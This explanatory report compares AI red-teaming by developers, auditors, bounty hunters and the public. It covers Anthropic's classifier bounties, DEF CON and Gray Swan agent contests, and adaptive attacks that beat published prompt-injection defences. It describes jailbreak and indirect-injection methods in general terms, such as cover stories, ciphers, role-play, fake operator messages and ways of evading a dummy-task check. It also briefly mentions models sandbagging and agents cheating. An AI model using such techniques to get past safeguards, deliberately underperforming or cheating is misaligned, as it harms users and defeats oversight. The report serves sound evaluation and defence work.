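# Outside and in-house red-teaming of AI models: what each finds and what each misses

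## Who tests AI models and what each tester can see

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Companies that build large AI models red-team each new one before they release it. Government institutes, hired auditors, university researchers, people seeking rewards, and amateurs also test these models, some before release and some after. Testers look for ways to get a model to help with a crime or a weapon, leak data, or act against its instructions. Each group sees a different part of the model, under different terms and on a different timetable, so they tend to find different things. In several cases since 2023, more than one group has tested the same model or defence, which makes it possible to compare what they found and missed.

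### A forged email from the bank

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a fake email from an elderly neighbour's bank requesting her password. The chatbot refuses because its developer trained it to turn down requests for help with fraud. That training is a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Another common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful.

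The person tries again, this time claiming to need a realistic sample for a fraud-awareness class they teach at the library, and the chatbot writes the email. The cover story is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the same story also produces fake invoices, fake charity appeals and every other sort of scam, it is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker has to learn only one technique.

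A company that wants to catch this before release has to decide what to look for. Its threat model is the list of harms, attackers and settings that its tests cover. Here the list might consist of fraud by one person without technical skill who types English into the ordinary chat window. Testers who work from that list may test thoroughly and still never learn that, if asked in Swahili, the chatbot writes the email without any cover story. They also wouldn't notice if it encouraged a lonely user to lend her savings to an online boyfriend, since that case involves no attacker.

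### Six groups of testers

In-house testers are the developer's own staff. Commissioned testers are outside bodies, including private auditors and government institutes, that work under an agreement with the developer. Independent testers are people the developer did not choose, such as academics, journalists and amateurs. Bounty hunters fall between commissioned and independent testers. They respond to a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report, and the developer sets the rules but usually does not choose the people. The table shows the usual arrangement for each group, though nearly every cell has exceptions.

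| Tester | What it can see | When it tests | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | In principle everything: versions without safeguards, weights, training data, internal logs | Before and after release | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses to release |
| Commissioned auditors | Prompts and answers; sometimes a version without safeguards or the model's reasoning; rarely weights, training data or logs | Mostly the last days or weeks before release | The developer, philanthropies, or both | Results that the developer has reviewed |
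| Government institutes | Much the same, with some deeper trials | Mostly before release | Taxpayers | Varies by agreement; most publish little |
| Academics | The public product; weights only where the developer releases them | Mostly after release | Universities and grants | Their own findings, if they accept the legal risk |
| Bounty hunters | Usually the public product | Mostly after release | The developer, per accepted flaw | Whatever the bounty's rules allow |
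| Amateurs | The public product | After release | Nobody | Their own findings, at the same legal risk |

Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they can only send prompts and read answers. Testers with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, above all its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place grey-box access between the two. A grey-box tester can, for instance, retrain the model on data they choose or see the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

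In the bank email example, a black-box tester can only keep inventing cover stories. The supply of stories is endless, so two thousand failures are weak evidence that the next attempt will fail. A grey-box tester can retrain the model until it stops refusing and then see how good a forgery it can write, which is a better guide to the worst case. A white-box tester can directly alter the model's internal activity, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

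More access does not help with every test, though. A tester who receives a version without safeguards can learn what the model can do, but not how well the safeguards work. Some defences also cover the whole service. For example, a developer may watch for customers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving testers special treatment spoils a test of such a defence. An amateur with ordinary accounts can test it properly, but risks a ban or a lawsuit. Some researchers therefore want a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

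A commissioned auditor's contract determines most of what the auditor can see and say. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. Auditors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI gives them early versions of a model and, when a test requires it, versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's written-out reasoning, where a tester can sometimes see that the model is underperforming on purpose. In return, OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy, and must approve it. The excerpts classify an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, though one exempts non-commercial research on the public version. An auditor who finds something alarming in an unreleased model therefore needs OpenAI's written consent to publish it before release.

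Outside testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough time for a team to run tests it has already built, but hardly enough to design a new one to investigate an unexpected result.

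OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release.

A few auditors now see much more than the table suggests. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also worked inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers make such access continuous. Outside scrutiny is also becoming less voluntary. The same paper cites Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

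Payment matters mainly because the developer chooses its assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the results. Even then, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains, every auditor has a reason to be lenient when a developer can shop around, because leniency wins repeat business. Brundage and colleagues suggest that even unpaid auditors may feel similar pressure, since they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. As an example of where such pressure can lead, they cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting alongside $25 million for auditing.

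Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they need permission to test an unreleased model. Britain's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Brundage and colleagues cite the two institutes' tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as examples of unusually deep access. They also find that governments rarely publish much about such work, though the British institute is the main exception.

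Academics, bounty hunters and amateurs mostly get access to a model when it is released to the public, though OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early access to the company's next models. Academics who want white-box access generally have to study models whose weights are public. Quinn, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, reports that Anthropic pays bounty hunters up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

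### How much of the testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, gives a rough idea of how much testing developers do themselves. It traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to whoever ran them and to those evaluators' funders. System cards are the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and risks at release. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations, about 353, themselves. Everyone else ran about 166, or a little over two per system card.

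Many AI developers use the same outside evaluators. These evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and one study found this funding more concentrated than chance would produce. Some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has invited proposals for work on testing what models can do.

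This count treats every evaluation cited in a system card equally, whether it took an afternoon of prompting or a month in a laboratory. Most academic work, bounty reports and amateur jailbreaks come after release and never appear in a system card, so outsiders may do far more than 32% of all testing. But developers also run in-house tests that they do not write up, so the true share could also be lower. The count's authors warn that they see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Disclosure is patchy. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. The count also does not measure results, so the other 68% of evaluations may have found nearly all the known flaws, or very few.

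### What a 1% success rate means

People who test safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. In the bank email example, a team tries each of 100 cover stories 100 times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next. If the chatbot writes the email in 100 of those 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate is 1%.

Two very different chatbots could produce that figure. With one, each cover story works about once in a hundred tries, at random. With the other, one cover story works every time and the remaining 99 never work.

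A fraudster can beat the leaky chatbot by trying repeatedly. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 98% after 392. Banning users after their tenth refusal would help a good deal, but it wouldn't protect the chatbot with the single hole, because a fraudster who has read about the right cover story on a forum needs only one attempt. The developer has to find that hole and close it. Bounty rules can favour one kind of flaw over the other. OpenAI accepts reports of text that hijacks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web) only if the attack works at least 50% of the time, which excludes a flaw that appears once in a hundred tries.

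The figure also depends on what the team counts as a success. If a cover story counts when it ever works, the leaky chatbot jumps from 1% to about 63%, while the one with the single hole stays at 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this sort of mismatch in published research. One study reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but it had picked the best of 392 answers per request for its own attack and allowed only one answer for the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, most of the elaborate jailbreaks tried on Llama 2 had scored below 60%, though with a different judge of success.

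The judge, which is often an AI model itself, is another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge scores one system at 46% and the other at 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Some requests labelled "harmful" in published test sets are also harmless; one set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. High success rates need as much scrutiny as low ones because many of the successes may come from near-copies of one attack, a problem that *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) raises.

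### Why testers miss flaws

In the cases since 2023 where one group found a flaw that another missed, the group that missed it may have tried too little, seen too little of the model, worked from the wrong list of harms, or had a reason not to look.

The remedy depends on why testers missed a flaw. If they put in too little effort, the same people would have found it with another month, but if they lacked access, another month of prompting may achieve very little. Effort is certainly scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time in the specialised outside bodies that test frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and that these bodies have a fraction of the developers' computing budgets.

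More time and access do little to help testers find a harm they are not looking for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Most scored close to zero on commitments to search for risks not yet identified, and the policies tended to keep to set categories such as biological weapons and hacking. These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in practice, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

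Testers may have a reason not to look for certain flaws, such as a release date, a client they want to keep, or a bounty that pays for some kinds of flaw but not others. This is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because a tester who never looked may publish much the same report as one who looked and found nothing.

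## Anthropic's jailbreak filters: one defence tested by machines, bounty hunters and the public

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since 2024, they have faced attacks from bounty hunters, automated tools and the general public, with results that seem to conflict. Invited bounty hunters spent thousands of hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, while a team in an open contest found one within a week. Anthropic changed the filters between rounds, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the rounds are similar enough to show how much a result depends on the rules of the test.

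### How the filters work

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the method, explains how the researchers turned such rules into filters. They had a version of Claude without safeguards write large numbers of requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. They translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each new fragment of text, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold,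 the filter cuts the answer off.

Adding the harmless examples spares innocent users from false alarms, and it also made the filters more than 40% better at resisting attacks. Anthropic sets the threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen limit, so a filter that flags chemistry homework as weapons work needs a looser threshold, which lets more attacks through.

### A bounty that nobody won

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part. It gave participants ten forbidden questions, described how the filters worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that answered all ten. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic usually quotes the low end, "over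 3,000 hours". It paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

Checking the answers directly would have meant building a weapon, so Sharma and colleagues compared them with answers from a model without safeguards. They used that model's answers to each question to draw up a checklist of details, and a grading model counted how many of those details appeared in a bounty hunter's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. Bounty hunters learned which answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could revise each report once.

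None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report passed on more than five. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so ten other questions might have given a different result.

One report did seem to succeed on all ten, because a software error let the model keep writing for up to 128 fragments of text after the filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, though a real attacker could have exploited the error too.

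Many of the best scores came from exploiting weaknesses in the grading rather than getting past the filters. Bounty hunters asked harmless-sounding versions of a question, or got the model to write very long answers, and earned checklist points for textbook laboratory advice. One answer to a question about a toxin never mentioned the toxin but scored 8 out of 12, when 5 was enough to pass.

The prototype was also close to unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty therefore showed that very strict filters could withstand attacks from a couple of hundred mostly experienced people, but not whether filters that customers would tolerate could do the same.

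### Ten thousand automated attacks

Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. They generated 10,000 attacks by combining known jailbreaks with ciphers, translations and rewordings, and added some attacks designed to beat filters. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

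The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, too little to distinguish from chance. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. Chemists would have been affected more, because the filters wrongly blocked 26% of the questions in a set of advanced chemistry problems.

The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues threw out attacks that failed even against a model without safeguards. When they replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' own prompts, a model without safeguards gave passing answers to only about 16%, ordinary Claude to about 14%, and Claude with both filters to 0.5%. Bounty hunters had often reworded their questions so heavily that even the model without safeguards no longer gave the forbidden answer. The pass rules also differed. An answer in the automated test needed to cover only a quarter of the checklist,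 including at least two harmful topics.

At a success rate of 4.4%, about 440 attacks still succeeded. No technique got the model to answer all ten test questions, so the automated test found no universal jailbreak either. But the test used a fixed list of prompts, whereas a person can change a failed attack and try again.

### A week open to the public

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic announced these results and invited anyone to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and ran until 10 February. It drew more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants. However, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these 339 as the people who got past the filters on the first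 question, so others may have tried and failed.

VentureBeat reported that an early interface bug let some people, including a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, move up the levels without jailbreaking anything. Anthropic offered no money at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* noted criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security work to volunteers. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

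Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 between them. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer as input for the last one. Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana each used several different jailbreaks. The most successful methods were familiar ones, such as ciphers, role-play and innocent substitutes for dangerous words.

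Anthropic's logs show that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in under three hours, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, though Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

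### Why the rounds disagree

| | Prototype bounty | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active, all invited | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 who passed the first level |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | Not comparable | About 3,700 hours |
| Pass mark | Half the score of an unguarded answer | A quarter of the checklist | 42% to 91% of an unguarded answer's score |
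| Feedback | Usually one revision per report | None | Automatic grading throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither total effort nor an easier pass mark explains why the public succeeded where the bounty hunters failed. The bounty hunters probably put in more hours, and the public usually had to extract more detail to pass, because the pass mark on seven of the eight public questions was more than half of the average unguarded score.

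Chance could explain much of the difference between the two results, and a single success is too little evidence to show that one version of the filters was weaker than the other. If both versions were equally hard to beat and each participant had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time. If the rate were instead one success per 3,700 hours of work, 4,720 hours would still produce none 28% of the time.

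Feedback probably mattered too, because members of the public could adjust an answer dozens of times until the grader accepted it, and the bounty hunters could not. Government testers have had even more help, because Anthropic let them see the filters' own scores. People trying to make a weapon would have no grader and could test an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, while in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

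Anthropic changed the feedback and the filters at the same time, so the data don't show how much of the effect came from each. Separating the two effects would have required similar groups of people to attack the same filters, some with the grader and some without it.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a success. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak, but four entrants got all eight answers, and it makes little difference to an attacker whether that takes one jailbreak or several. The prototype's count of zero depends on the definition too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper from Anthropic, counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answers at least six of eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports on the prototype contained answers to at least seven of ten questions in that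 much detail. By roughly the later rule, the prototype had up to nine serious flaws instead of none, although some of those reports had gamed the grader.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. It therefore does not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption about time because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a novice might get a useful plan from the model in a short session and then carry it out without further help.

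### Whether a jailbreak helps anyone

An answer that passes the checklist may still be of little use to an attacker. The winning answers in the public challenge generally scored well below unguarded ones. On the sixth question, for example, they scored 6.0 against 9.6. The second question was an exception, where they scored 4.8 against an average of 4.4 for unguarded answers. Anthropic points out that contestants moved on as soon as they passed, so the winning scores may understate what they could have extracted.

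Anthropic tested usefulness more directly in a trial with 24 people who had a scientific background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight could search the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever the model refused. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

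This jailbreak therefore gave no measurable capability gain, meaning help beyond what people get from tools they already have. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally useless. Results from Cunningham and colleagues give that warning some support. On a set of hard science questions, one jailbreak cut the model's score from 74% to 32%, but another cut it only to 49%. An attacker might well find a third that lowers the score less.

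### The next generation of filters

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The bounty and other red-teaming uncovered several working jailbreaks. Most produced poor answers, and Anthropic reported that it had an effective fix for each.

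Both failed and successful attacks are useful for training filters. In one experiment, Anthropic took attacks from the first half of the prototype bounty, had a model write variations on them, and trained the filters on the result. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the training also raised the rate of false alarms on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

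One filter checked requests and the other checked answers, a weakness that new training data could not fully fix. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single filter that checks each answer together with the request. Because this took 50% more computing power, they then added a less demanding first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main filter. In the latest version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. This version refused 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic puts its computing overhead at about 1%.

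Bounty hunters attacked all four versions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The two-stage version allows the cleanest comparison between groups of testers, because two groups attacked the same system. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a well-equipped specialist couldn't find one.

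The test results for the latest version are also weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. If it were exactly as weak as the two-stage version, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious flaw about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the original pair of filters, that would still happen about 12% of the time. Testers spent 1,736 hours on it, less than half the time it took to produce one universal jailbreak in the public challenge.

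Anthropic also changed the bounty's rules for the last two versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their checklists, which should have helped them. But it cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gave people less reason to report partial successes. Some of the fall in serious flaws could come from these lower rewards rather than from better filters.

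### Contractors without filters

All of these rounds tested filters that were running, but in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off for many of its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker.

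In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included filters that Anthropic had assessed through bounties and other red-teaming. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the company then raised its risk rating, though no higher than "low". Bounty hunters could not have found the gap, because the accounts Anthropic gave them went through the filters. A contractor, or an auditor with access to the company's internal settings, might have noticed it.

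## Public attack contests and university tests of published defences

Anthropic's public challenge followed a series of open contests that began at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. At the conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly assigned model. CyberScoop lists tasks such as extracting a stored credit card number, or getting a model to claim sentience, stereotype a group of people or explain how to spy on someone.

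The White House expected the data to help show how well the companies' safeguards worked (*Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, 2023). Random assignment would have made the comparison fair, but the organisers had agreed to keep the models anonymous, so the public could not tell from the results whose safeguards worked best. Much of what the organisers published measures participation. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person.

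AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a retrospective by one of the organisers, reports that a single message could be enough to make any of the models produce bad arithmetic or the credit card number. It also reports that on 15 of the 20 tasks, the conversations judges accepted as successes were shorter than those they rejected. The organiser's main lesson was that an event this large, with rival companies' models side by side, was possible. The next year's event dropped the comparison and had participants report flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

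### Two thousand people against 22 agents

By 2025, the contests had moved from chatbots to agents, which can do damage by themselves when they shop, send email or edit files.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest on its Arena website. Its sponsors included Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers from Gray Swan and the institute report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models from eight developers. Some of the models were not yet public, and contestants did not know which one they were attacking.

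The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. In each, the model acted as an agent with simulated tools and a policy to follow, and contestants had to make it break the policy in a particular way. In one scenario, the agent was shopping for a 14-year-old, and contestants tried to get it to buy a gun. In another, they tried to get a medical assistant to disclose a different patient's records. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, and human experts settled appeals.

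Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. The paper's overall success rate of 12.7% is much higher than one in 29 because it divides successes by user sessions rather than by attempts.

The rate depended heavily on how the attack reached the agent. In a direct attack, the contestant talks to the agent as its user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, email or log file.

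| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a harmful goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. They are also worse for the user, who hasn't asked for anything improper and may never see the planted text.

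The researchers then replayed successful attacks against other models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks were templates that worked with almost any forbidden request. A single message based on one template produced violations for 58% of the target behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

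Templates like this make the total of 62,000 hard to interpret. Some of the prize money depended on how many successes a contestant had, which gave contestants a reason to reuse whatever worked, so the number of distinct flaws must be far smaller.

The researchers also selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Models broke their policies on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all behaviours when given ten. Someone with a good collection of old attacks therefore needed few tries, even against a model that contestants had never attacked.

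Larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar abilities, but their attack success rates differed substantially. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Across all the models, the more capable ones showed a weak tendency to resist better. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest attack success rates, which suggests that a developer's safety work matters more than the size of its models, though the contest wasn't designed to test that.

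### The relaunched Arena and the company's own tests

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks developers have made their models much more robust since the first Arena contest in September 2024. By his account, contestants back then could jailbreak some open models from Chinese developers within minutes, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day.

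Attacking AI models now takes more technical skill. The most successful contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking chatbots, but an attack on an agent may require setting up a test environment and hiding text or images where the agent will find them. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. That makes it harder to compare contests over time, because a falling success rate could mean better models or fewer good attackers.

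Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a different kind of evidence because it mainly reports the company's own testing. Gray Swan's researchers write the 17 benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results, drawing on the public contests for attacks.

On these tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. The tracker also lists results from a public contest in November 2026, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

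The ranking of developers depends on the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least on ordinary tasks all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. Small differences between models mean little on either test. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

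No developer commissions the tracker, and Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is ranking some of its customers. Kahn names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that Gray Swan helps to test models before release.

### Twelve defences that seemed to work

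Contests mostly test whole models. Researchers also publish defences as separate methods that any developer can adopt, usually with a test in which hardly any attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences again. The team included people from ETH Zürich and Northeastern University as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

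The papers that introduced most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Spotlighting, which marks the text that a model should trust, let through as little as 1% of the ready-made attacks in a standard benchmark. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any outside text, did the same. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, had a reported rate of 2%.

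Those tests used existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program proposes prompts, tries them, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising prompts. In another, the attacking model is trained further during the attack.

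| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
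| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 95% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat it.

The successful attacks help explain why the defences failed. Many that beat the training-based defences imitated messages from the system's operator. Those that beat the filters often looked like routine office instructions, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch such a note would also block many genuine ones.

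Tests of the MELON defence give some idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent repeats the same actions, since those actions must come from the outside text, not the user. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked told the agent to ignore the planted instructions during the dummy task, and succeeded 95% of the time.

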